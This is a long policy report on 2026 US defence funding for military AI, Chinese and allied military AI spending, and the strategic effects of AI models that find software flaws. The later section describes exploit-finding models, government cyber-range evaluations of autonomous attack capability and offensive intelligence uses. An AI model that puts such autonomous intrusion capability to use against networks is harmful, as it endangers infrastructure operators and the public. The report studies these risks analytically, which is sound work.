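In 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to give defence an extra $150 billion. In February 2026 the chairs of the House and Senate armed services committees proposed using it again to add $450 billion, and members of their own party objected within days. Roll Call's *Members split on plan to use reconciliation again to boost defense* (2026) reported that Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, had already complained that one-off funding was no substitute for steady annual funding. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the same subcommittee, wanted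 the Pentagon to explain how it had spent the first $150 billion before asking for more.

Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, defended the plan in April, saying that reconciliation suited one-time increases and gave the Pentagon more freedom over when to commit the money. That is a reasonable argument for building a data centre, which is a large one-time cost, but a much weaker one for operations, which make up more than a quarter of the AI computing plan. A computing centre needs power, staff and new chips for as long as it is in use.

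The plan also took away the appropriations committees' usual say over the money, because in reconciliation the armed services committees write the defence provisions. The House Appropriations Committee called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Ken Calvert, who chairs its defence subcommittee, told Air Force officials to put their priorities in the base budget or in an emergency request. The appropriators were protecting their own authority, but they were also right that the approach was risky.

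In June McConnell said that another reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option", and Collins agreed. Republicans had a very small majority in the House and could expect no Democratic votes, so the plan could not pass if many Republicans opposed it. Hegseth still insisted in October that the administration would seek at least $350 billion whatever happened in the midterm elections, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026).

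The Democrats then won both chambers and take control in January. A party can use reconciliation to pass its own programme only while it holds both chambers. McDougall (2026) reported in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a cap of $1 trillion, which is less than the Pentagon's base request alone.

In early December Trump said that his $1.5 trillion "cannot be cut!" A few days later his budget director, Russell Vought, said the White House was no longer considering reconciliation for next year and would look for "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*). Any other way to pass new spending will probably need Democratic votes.

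### What the money would buy

Even if Congress granted the full request, much of the money would not go to AI. The Pentagon sought $53.6 billion for the autonomous warfare group through reconciliation, of which $4.5 billion, or about 8 per cent, would go to the software and controls that let uncrewed systems work together. The largest item is $16.9 billion for drones and other vehicles. Another $14.4 billion would protect more than 250 sites from enemy drones, partly with interceptors and fixed defences. The rest would pay for logistics ($13.5 billion), including leased sites and thousands of containers, and for staff, training and exercises ($4.3 billion).

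The war with Iran competes for the same funds. In June the White House asked for $67 billion for the war, and Congress had not approved the money by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Until it does, the Pentagon has to pay for the war from its existing budgets. The most likely source is the operation and maintenance account, which covers fuel, repairs, training and much of the forces' software. The running costs in the AI computing plan would come from an account of the same kind.

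The war has also used up missiles, and both parties strongly support replacing them. The Senate bill includes $47.2 billion for munitions, more than ten times its funding for the autonomous warfare group. Collins has been looking for a compromise that would refill the stockpiles without paying for further attacks on Iran.

The House bill would let Hegseth cut $1 billion from across the Pentagon on the assumption that AI tools make the work cheaper, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Defense Bill Summary*. The Democrats oppose the provision and call the assumption false. If the savings don't appear, the cut would fall on other work.

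Money that Congress has already granted can be hard to trace. A normal spending bill comes with a report that ties each provision to a line in the budget. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 reconciliation law had no such report and granted some of its money for broad purposes instead of specific programmes. This helps explain why Coons could not tell where the first $150 billion had gone. A second such law would have made it difficult to check how much of the $46 billion for AI computing had produced working computers.

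### What the gap shows about race pressure

Congress did not find a way to pay for AI computing, which suggests that fear of China does not decide American budgets. It moved $69 billion of other items into a draft of the base budget, and missiles and missile defence did far better than AI. The White House made a similar choice in April, when it put almost all of its AI money, along with repairs to barracks, into reconciliation despite having heard the objections to it in February.

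But the gap is a poor measure of how much Congress worries about China. Most of the Republicans who blocked the plan want more defence spending but objected to the method. Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, cited China's rapid military expansion as a reason to pass the bill that has no money for the AI Arsenal. McConnell also accepted that the threats were real, but argued that one-time surges of cash were not enough to meet them.

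The size of the request may also exaggerate the pressure to keep up with China. Trump had announced his $1.5 trillion goal by February, about two months before the Pentagon published its detailed plans. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, guessed at the time that reconciliation was a way to "help the president get the number he wants". If she was right, officials had a total to reach before they had a list of what they needed. Part of the request would then reflect a domestic push, which Richardson's equations count as grievance.

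The Pentagon justified the computing plan mainly on the grounds that separate clusters of chips are wasteful, and the drone plan by citing lessons from recent conflicts. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, put more weight on the rivalry with China. He told Ernst's subcommittee that China was copying American models and that the United States had to protect a lead of six to twelve months.

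The request for autonomous systems rose sharply seven months after China's military parade of September 2025. The timing fits a reaction to the parade and a reaction to the wars in Ukraine and Iran equally well. Less than a third of the autonomous warfare group's money would buy drones and vehicles of the general kind that China displayed.

Even so, the draft bills would provide large increases. The House committee's $1 billion is more than four times the group's 2026 budget, and $3 billion would be 13 times as much. Race pressure, or the example of recent wars, has been strong enough to win that kind of growth for a small programme, but not to displace spending on submarines and missiles or override the appropriators' control of the budget.

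Cuts to other weapons would be better evidence of how much the Pentagon fears falling behind than requests for extra money. Requests are easy to make, whereas cancelling ships or aircraft means a fight with the services that want them and the members of Congress whose districts build them. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Kristen Smith, 2026) reported that Michael said in June the Pentagon would consider sacrificing some expensive conventional weapons to protect its drones if reconciliation failed. After it failed, however, the White House asked Congress for permission to start building a battleship.

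## How China and other states fund and direct military AI

China's leaders have difficulty getting the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese armed forces, to absorb technology that increasingly comes from civilian firms. No legislature can refuse them money, whereas the US Congress has so far refused to fund the Pentagon's AI computing plan.

### Plans, funds and civil-military fusion

Every five years the Communist Party's Central Committee recommends national priorities and the government turns them into a plan. The legislature adopted the 15th plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. According to Nishanth P's *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, the plan's military priority is "intelligentised" warfare, the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) term for fighting with AI and similar technologies. This is the last major planning cycle before 2035,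 when President Xi Jinping wants military modernisation to be basically complete (Liao and Arostegui, 2026, *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?*).

China's five-year plans set priorities for officials but leave the sums to annual budgets. The new plan is the first under Xi to mention unmanned and intelligent warfare. It also promises better "green channels", or fast tracks, for bringing advanced civilian technology into military use. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang treats that promise as a sign that earlier efforts fell short. Xi set up a commission for civil-military fusion in 2017. Two years later the PLA's newspaper complained that progress was slow or stalling in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still revising the certificates that firms need before they can sell to the armed forces.

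The policy predates Xi's leadership. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged military factories to make civilian goods, partly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced civil-military fusion in 2007, and Xi has made it a main part of his defence policy. The policy is meant to give the PLA access to civilian technology and make state-owned arms companies compete for orders, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Officials now use the term less in public. In EUCLERA's English translation of the plan, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the chapter on the subject is titled "Consolidation and Enhancement of the Integrated National Strategies and Strategic Capabilities".

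Tang's evidence suggests that Beijing cannot, or at least cannot yet, turn fusion on at will. American commentary often says otherwise. The Cipher Brief, for example, writes that China "can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow". Kahl and Mitre's "structural advantage" so far describes the policy's aim better than its results.

State investment funds operate earlier in the supply chain, buying stakes in companies instead of giving grants. Much of their capital comes from state banks and state-owned firms. The third round of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). It is not labelled as military, but the PLA also needs chips. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judges that Chinese government-led funding for AI probably exceeds US federal and state government spending, while private investment is far larger in the United States.

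The state also steers the building of data centres. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops in 2025 (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). By 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

Chinese universities do a larger share of their country's military AI work than American universities do. In an earlier CSET comparison of 119 Chinese and 300 American military AI contracts, universities won 14 per cent of the Chinese contracts and 3 per cent of the American ones. The most important Chinese universities in this work are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", public universities that the industry ministry oversees and that work closely with the PLA. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an won 33 AI contracts in 2023 and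 2024, including one worth almost $700,000 to design and test an algorithm. Harbin Engineering University won a contract for software that reassigns tasks within a swarm of underwater drones.

### What procurement notices show

Those two examples come from a study by McFaul and colleagues at CSET, which is the most detailed public account of who sells AI to the PLA. They collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched a larger set of documents by keyword, used language models to sort the results and extract prices and names, and then checked a sample by hand. They counted any contract that supported AI-enabled or autonomous technology, a definition broad enough to include logistics systems and virtual-reality equipment. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the researchers looked up the ownership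 of the 338 that had won at least two.

Of those 338 suppliers, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. The state-owned companies' contracts were worth more, averaging about $747,000 against $170,000 for the other firms. CETC, a state electronics group that makes radars and software for drone swarms, won 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, won 20, the most of any company without a declared state owner. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state companies or institutions with long-standing defence links.

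So newer firms do win military contracts, mostly small ones, though McFaul and colleagues don't attribute this to civil-military fusion. Many of the firms that declare no state owner almost certainly have indirect ties to the state. Among the bidders named in contract notices, the study found that such firms won 61 per cent of the time and state companies 63 per cent. Each notice names only the three best bidders, so the true success rates are lower and may differ more, which makes the similar figures weak evidence of real competition.

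The number of notices rose by 20 per cent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study reports the increase as 16 per cent. Their disclosed value rose by 12.5 per cent, faster than the official defence budget, which grew by 7.2 per cent in 2024. These figures cover only one year's change, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 requests from the same two years in which the PLA invited companies to propose AI-related products. They read a large share by hand, concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. The PLA asked for software to support commanders' decisions, tools to detect backdoors in computer networks, and systems to generate and recognise deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than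 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most budgets were small, deadlines were often three to six months, and the researchers found no request for a major weapon. They concluded that the PLA was trying out many things quickly and expected some to fail.

Many of the requests were for ways to find ships and submarines or to counter satellites, areas in which the US military is strong. This is consistent with China reacting to American power. Other requests have domestic causes. The PLA wants machines to support decisions partly because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgement, and its interest in recognising faces and monitoring phones comes partly from concerns about internal security.

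The requests also show why fusion is slow. Many required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some of the start-ups the policy is supposed to attract. The PLA still requested models by name from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. The requests don't show whether anyone delivered a working product.

### Why no reliable total exists

The contracts with a published price in the CSET study add up to $535.5 million over two years. That is about $270 million a year, or roughly 0.1 per cent of China's official defence budget for 2025. The total is a minimum because more than a quarter of the notices give no price, classified purchases are missing, and a company that does well in a public tender can go on to win contracts that the PLA never advertises.

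Another method is to find the share of sampled procurement records that concern AI and apply it to the whole budget. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier study, identified 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 records, or about 0.5 per cent. That share of the official 2025 budget would be $1.2 billion. But the proportion of records that concern AI isn't the proportion of money spent on it, most of a defence budget doesn't go on equipment, and secret purchases may include far more AI than public ones.

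Analysts also disagree on the size of the whole budget. The table shows the official figure for 2025 and three outside estimates. The first two appear in CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, and the last is from the Lowy Institute in Australia.

| Source | Chinese defence spending, 2025 | Above the official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | $246.5 billion | – |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | $335.5 billion | 36% |
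| International Institute for Strategic Studies | $341 billion | 38% |
| Lowy Institute | $507 billion | 106% |

The Lowy Institute took an academic estimate for 2024 and added 7 per cent, the average growth of the past decade. The Pentagon estimates that China spends 32 to 63 per cent more than the official figure, a range closer to the two lower estimates. In 2002 the Pentagon thought China might be spending four times what it declared, so the official figures may have become more accurate.

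Much of the disagreement concerns research. The Strategist's *Despite a supposedly defensive policy, China's military budget rises fast* explains that outside analysts include research that the armed forces don't pay for. Deciding what to include is harder for AI than for most technologies. If a state fund finances a chip factory that supplies both phone makers and the PLA, no accounting rule settles how much of the investment is military.

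China's government proposed a defence budget of 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.9 billion) for 2026, up 7 per cent, the smallest increase since 2021, according to *Defense budget pegged at 1.91t yuan, up 7%* (Zhao, 2026). That increase lies between the growth Michael Wallace considered normal and the 10 per cent he took as a sign of a race. His test uses growth after inflation, but prices in China have been falling, so the money buys more, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington points out (FDD, 2026). Growth averaged 12.7 per cent a year between 2001 and 2014, according to the Lowy Institute, so China's military spending looked more like an arms race before its national AI plan than it has since.

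### What Washington and Beijing say about China's aims

The US intelligence agencies presented their annual threat assessment to the Senate on 18 March 2026. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the assessment gives AI much more space than the two previous editions and treats it as a force that affects every other threat. The agencies say China is spreading AI at scale at home and abroad, helped by a large pool of talent, extensive data, government funding and foreign partnerships. Their warning that Beijing wants to overtake the United States in AI by 2030 also appeared in the 2025 edition, and China set itself the same deadline in a plan it published in 2017.

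Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, told senators that China wants forces that can deter the United States and its allies in the region and, if necessary, seize Taiwan, though it probably prefers to gain the island without a war. She also allowed for a defensive motive, saying that China was building up its power partly "to fend off threats to their interests".

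Chinese officials say the motive is entirely defensive. Without naming the United States, the new five-year plan warns that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats" and that rivalry between major countries is more intense than ever. The 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, openly accused the United States of using technological innovation to pursue absolute military superiority, and warned that China risked being surprised by new technology and falling a generation behind. StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S* reported that, after the American assessment of March 2025, the embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu said Washington had long "hyped up" the China threat as an excuse to maintain its military hegemony.

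Chinese state media also describe the country's defence spending as modest, as in KBC's *China announces 7% defense budget increase, experts term single-digit growth reasonable*, which is based on a report by the state news agency Xinhua. By official figures, China spends about a third as much as the United States (Ehret, 2026, *China boosts military spending with eyes on US, Taiwan*), but the gap is smaller if the higher outside estimates are right.

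*China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan*, from the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, argues that US export controls and investment barriers have "institutionalized" the Chinese push into AI. On this view, restrictions meant to slow China have given it a lasting reason to make its own chips. Chinese specialists who write about military AI tend to focus on weaknesses. Probasco and colleagues report that they often mention how hard it is to keep networks secure in peace and war.

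Each government thus describes its own build-up as an answer to the other's, as the security dilemma predicts. Taiwan is a partial exception, because Beijing would want to control the island even if the United States had no military AI. That aim therefore belongs in the grievance term of Richardson's equations, though American arms increase what China spends on it by making it harder to achieve.

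### The shortage of chips

China has plenty of electricity for AI but far fewer advanced chips than the United States. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The site has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November 2026 estimate in *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an American chip commonly used as a yardstick, which would give Colossus 2 the equivalent of more than a million. Horinger has cost an estimated $6.4 billion, about a seventh of what the Pentagon requested for AI computing.

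Huawei doesn't publish these numbers, so Epoch AI worked them out from satellite images, company disclosures and estimates of chip supply. The size of the cooling equipment shows how much heat the buildings can shed, and therefore how much power the chips inside can use. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the cooling on four buildings could handle 286 megawatts, close to the 304 megawatts of the site's substation.

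Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese data centre using Huawei chips would do 40 per cent as much computing on the same power. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Horinger should grow by about three-quarters by early 2028, but Colossus 2 is growing too.

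A comparison of two sites can't show how much computing power China has in total, and even the US government lacks the information to know how China uses it, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Horinger is also not a military site. The shortage matters most for training frontier models and running them at large scale. Software that picks out a ship in a satellite image needs far less computing power, and much of what the PLA requested in 2023 and 2024 was of this narrower kind. Even so, some of its requests were for Nvidia and AMD chips, which suggests that Chinese substitutes were not good enough or not available.

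### Ukraine and Russia

Budgets elsewhere also tend to include AI in larger programmes without listing it separately. In 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry planned to spend about $2.6 billion on some 4.5 million small attack drones, most of which a pilot steers by video. When President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered a separate military branch for drones in February 2024, he said that they had proved their worth in battle on land, at sea and in the air. Ukraine is fighting a larger enemy and buys whatever works, including software that keeps drones on course through jamming.

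Russia budgeted 13.5 trillion roubles (about $145 billion) for defence in 2025 and gives no figure for AI. It set up a drone branch that year, after Ukraine had done so, and President Vladimir Putin justified it by citing the role of drones in the fighting. Each army has copied the other's successful ideas within months, much faster than any visible reaction between the United States and China. Russia also wants to offset American military advantages, a motive older than the war. Gabbard told senators that it was investing in its arms industry and in advanced systems designed for that purpose. She expected Russia to continue its slow war of attrition until it considered its objectives achieved, so wartime demand for drones may last for some time.

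Richer countries are also learning from Ukraine's wartime use of AI. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine had shown how to build AI into drone operations and adapt it during battle, while the United States was "still learning".

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called Russia "an immediate and pressing threat" and drew heavily on the war in Ukraine. Its main AI project is a "digital targeting web", a network that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that, for example, a ship's radar could find a target for a drone. The government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations and promised more than £1 billion to deliver the network in 2027.

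British ministers endorsed the programme well before they had settled how to fund it, a difficulty similar to the Pentagon's. A separate Defence Investment Plan was supposed to set out which projects would get money and when. The government had promised it for autumn 2025, but it had still not appeared at the start of 2026. Britain is reacting to its rival Russia with a model taken from Ukraine, a partner at war.

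### South Korea

South Korea has a shrinking army and a hostile neighbour in North Korea. In October 2025 President Lee Jae-myung proposed raising the defence budget by 8.2 per cent to 66.3 trillion won, or about $47 billion, and promised to invest in AI combat robots and autonomous drones. The legislature later approved slightly less. The growing threat from North Korea is the obvious reason for the increase. North Korea sent more than 11,000 troops to fight for Russia in 2024, and Gabbard said that its forces had gained experience of modern warfare there.

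But South Korea would probably be buying such machines even if North Korea had made no military advances. Its birth rate is among the lowest in the world, and its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to some 450,000. South Korea wants to keep so many posts filled because of its rivalry with the North, and it is turning to AI, including robots that guard the border, in large part because it has too few young men for those posts.

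## Why AI that finds software flaws increases pressure on governments

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a general-purpose model that proved extremely good at finding software vulnerabilities. Governments had to assume that their rivals would soon have a similar model and use it to search their networks for flaws.

### From a flaw to a repair or an attack

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider do things the program should forbid. Researchers look for these flaws by reading the source code (the text that programmers write) or by feeding the program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it fails. If the source code is secret, they work backwards from the finished program. When they find a failure, they still have to learn whether someone could use it to take control or read private data. They often prove it can be used this way by writing an exploit,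 which is code that does so.

Someone who finds a software flaw can tell the software's maker, who writes a repair, called a patch, for users to install. Or they can keep quiet and use the flaw to break into systems that run the software. The search is the same either way, so a tool that speeds it up helps both attackers and defenders. An exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, also helps defenders, because it shows the maker that the flaw is serious.

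Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, spent two weeks using several models to search a copy of their own research platform for flaws. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. An attacker who found that flaw first could have used it to get in.

Mythos, an AI model, found flaws in widely used open-source code that human experts and millions of automated tests had missed. One was 27 years old. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, rated the model close to the very best human experts. He advises Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge. In the same discussion, Michael Sulmeyer, who ran cyber policy at the Pentagon, recalled that one of the original developers of some of the software went silent when they spoke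 about it.

When a US agency finds a software flaw, officials use the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to disclose it or keep it secret. They weigh the flaw's value for spying or attack against the danger of leaving everyone who uses the software exposed. Sulmeyer supports the process but says it disappoints when officials warn a company and the company is slow to fix the flaw. A model that finds hundreds of flaws would make such delays more common.

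### How a cyber race differs from a missile race

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misleading for cyber operations, in ways that affect how governments react to one another. CIA director John Ratcliffe made the comparison when he called AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

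A software flaw is useful to an attacker only while the other side doesn't know about it, so a government can't reveal it as a deterrent the way it can a missile. Buchanan thinks that a government with offensive plans for a model like Mythos would say nothing about the model, so that nobody went looking for the flaws it had found. The government would use it to enter networks quietly and stay there, collecting intelligence or preparing for sabotage. American planners could see some of China's drones at its September 2025 parade, but they have no similar way to judge its stock of software flaws, so they are more likely to assume the worst.

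Flaws can also become worthless to an attacker as soon as someone else finds and reports them, whereas a missile keeps its value for decades. Sulmeyer describes cyber operations as a race between attackers exploiting a problem and defenders finding it, fixing it and distributing the fix. An agency therefore has to keep replacing its stock of flaws, and each better model lets it do so faster. Unlike in a missile race, a country can disarm its rivals without a treaty by repairing the software they planned to attack. Because much of the world uses the same software, the repair also destroys part of the country's own stock and protects any rival that installs it.

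A country that decides not to use AI to find software flaws leaves them in its own networks for others to find, whereas deciding not to build a missile doesn't make its cities easier to hit. Chinese hackers got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids during the Biden administration, in campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. General Joshua Rudd leads the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), he told senators that China was trying to embed itself in American infrastructure so that it could attack in a crisis. He added that "adversaries employ AI for similar purposes as we do".

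This exposure explains why a former official described giving up Mythos as "unilateral disarmament". But the phrase covers both defensive and offensive uses, which a government could separate. If the NSA stopped using Mythos to find and repair flaws in American networks, those networks would be less safe whatever other countries did. If it stopped using Mythos against foreign networks, it would lose intelligence and options for attack, but American systems would be no easier to enter. Repairing one's own software is as close as cyber policy comes to Robert Jervis's example of a householder who puts bars on the windows, which protects the house without endangering others. However, a rival can't tell which use an agency intends, and the NSA was testing Mythos for both.

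### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending when both sides spend the same amount. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, the security dilemma is milder and governments have less reason to fear each other's models.

The main argument that AI flaw-finding favours attackers is that repairs are slow. A maker may take a long time to write a patch, and users often take even longer to install it. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who study it to learn what it repairs. Web browsers now restart themselves to install updates, but the computers in a power station may run for months or years without interruption. Some software no longer has a maker to repair it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now tells organisations to patch within hours, not days, according to Help Net Security's *AI models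 crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Many industrial operators can't patch that quickly.

Attackers can also use AI to work on a larger scale. Buchanan points out that the most damaging cyberattacks were automated long before today's models. NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, spread by itself and probably did more than $10 billion of damage. But automation can also fail. Russian hackers caused a blackout in Ukraine by hand in 2015, and their automated attack a year later cut power for only about an hour. A model that can adapt to what it finds might avoid such failures. Sulmeyer expects AI to help at every stage of an intrusion, perhaps most with staying hidden once inside.

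Defenders of a closed program have an advantage because they have its source code. They can have a model check the code before release, while attackers usually have only the finished program and must work backwards from it. Defenders lose this advantage with open-source code, which is where the 27-year-old flaw was.

Defenders can also get a new model first. According to Just Security, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos to about 50 industry partners, including Apple and Google, so that they could repair important software before others had a similar tool. In the hopeful outcome Buchanan and Sulmeyer describe, defenders fix most of the old flaws and check new code before releasing it. Sulmeyer doubted that society would manage this, but knew of no better way to give defenders a chance at that scale.

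Much depends on how long defenders' head start lasts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the best closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. In mid-2026 the open models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A power company that can interrupt its systems only once a year could miss the entire head start. Once an open model is released, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it. Open models may also be very cheap to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far.

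OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* argues that the AI arms race favours attackers. Its main example is Tulongfeng, a system from the Chinese security company 360 that many regard as China's answer to Mythos. But 360 also announced Yitianzhen, which automates defence, and the announcements don't show how well either system works. Whether AI favours attackers probably depends on the kind of software. Companies that can update their products quickly may benefit, while hospitals, utilities and others with old equipment face a dangerous period before any long-term benefit. Governments depend on both kinds of software, so they can't count on AI to favour defence.

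### How Washington reacted to Mythos

Anthropic restricted Mythos because of the harm its misuse could do. The company estimated that comparable tools could be widely available in 6 to 24 months. About two months before the announcement, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models. The Pentagon had therefore barred itself from using what might be the most powerful new cyberweapon in history, and one former official told The New York Times that "panic set in".

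The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was nevertheless using the model by 19 April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). So was the Commerce Department's AI testing institute. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, still had no access at the end of the month. The NSA, which attacks as well as defends, got the model before CISA, whose job is only to defend. This may reflect confused negotiations more than a deliberate choice, but it is the wrong order if the main concern is protecting American networks.

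Meanwhile, Cyber Command was building systems that could switch from one company's model to another's. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, said the systems should work even if operators wanted an open-source model made in China.

In May Politico reported that Rudd had set up a task force across Cyber Command and the NSA to work out how models from companies such as OpenAI and Google can run safely on "high-side" networks, which have the highest levels of classification. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise and a Cyber Command officer leads the work. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, called the task force a necessity and said that AI was becoming essential to both attack and defence. Gizmodo compared its aims to those of Project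 Glasswing, but Glasswing's partners repair software, while the task force, in Politico's words, is to study the use of AI "in all aspects" of the Pentagon's missions.

About six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA by early June to help it use Mythos, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of a *Financial Times* report (2026). It was not clear then whether the agency was using the model in attacks. In August, officials told The New York Times that its use was "experimental".

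Senator Mark Warner said in June that, according to Rudd, Mythos had broken into almost all of America's classified systems within hours during a test. An official then made a much weaker claim to the Associated Press: the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*, 2026). Anyone in Beijing who heard only Warner's version would have had good reason to wonder what the NSA could now do to Chinese systems.

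In the same month, the US government barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, including some of the engineers who had built them. Agencies, banks and large firms in allied countries lost access without warning, as did AISI, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said that every nation would now be asking what it needed "to achieve sovereignty". Washington lifted the ban after two weeks without giving a reason, but the ban had already shown allies the risk of relying on American models and given them a motive to build their own.

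### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Fear of China weakened a safety measure that the White House had planned in response to Mythos. A draft executive order would have required companies to submit new models for a government review of up to 90 days. David Sacks, who had run the administration's AI policy, was among those who persuaded Trump that this would help Chinese competitors. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying that he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). On 2 June he signed a new version that cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

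The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a voluntary scheme. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval, so it gives officials no power to delay a release, whatever the test results.

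Other parts of the order deal with slow repairs. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must form a clearinghouse with industry that checks reported flaws, decides which to repair first and helps distribute the patches. CISA must also help places such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These defensive measures would make Americans safer without threatening anyone. But the order also gives the NSA a central role in early testing, and the agency has offensive uses for what it learns. Access will be subject to limits on use, which the order doesn't specify.

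In August it was unclear whether the programme was fully running. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that month that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to developers, according to ExecutiveGov. By then the White House had exempted open-weight models from the programme. An executive whose company had been briefed told The New York Times that the exemption made no sense, because such models can be just as dangerous. Officials can download and test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but only after its release, when nobody can recall it.

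### How fast cyber ability is growing

AISI measures progress by the length of cyber task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. Length here means how long the task would take a human expert, which AISI estimates, having timed experts on more than a third of its tasks. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 the figure was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which would mean a nearly sixfold increase in a year.

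According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt, so the tests could no longer show its limits. AISI had only a few human timings for those tasks, which makes the exact rate of progress uncertain, but capability is clearly increasing.

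It also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In one called The Last Ones, a model has to complete a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, but the network had no active defences. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has security software and no deliberately planted route for an attack. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

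| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

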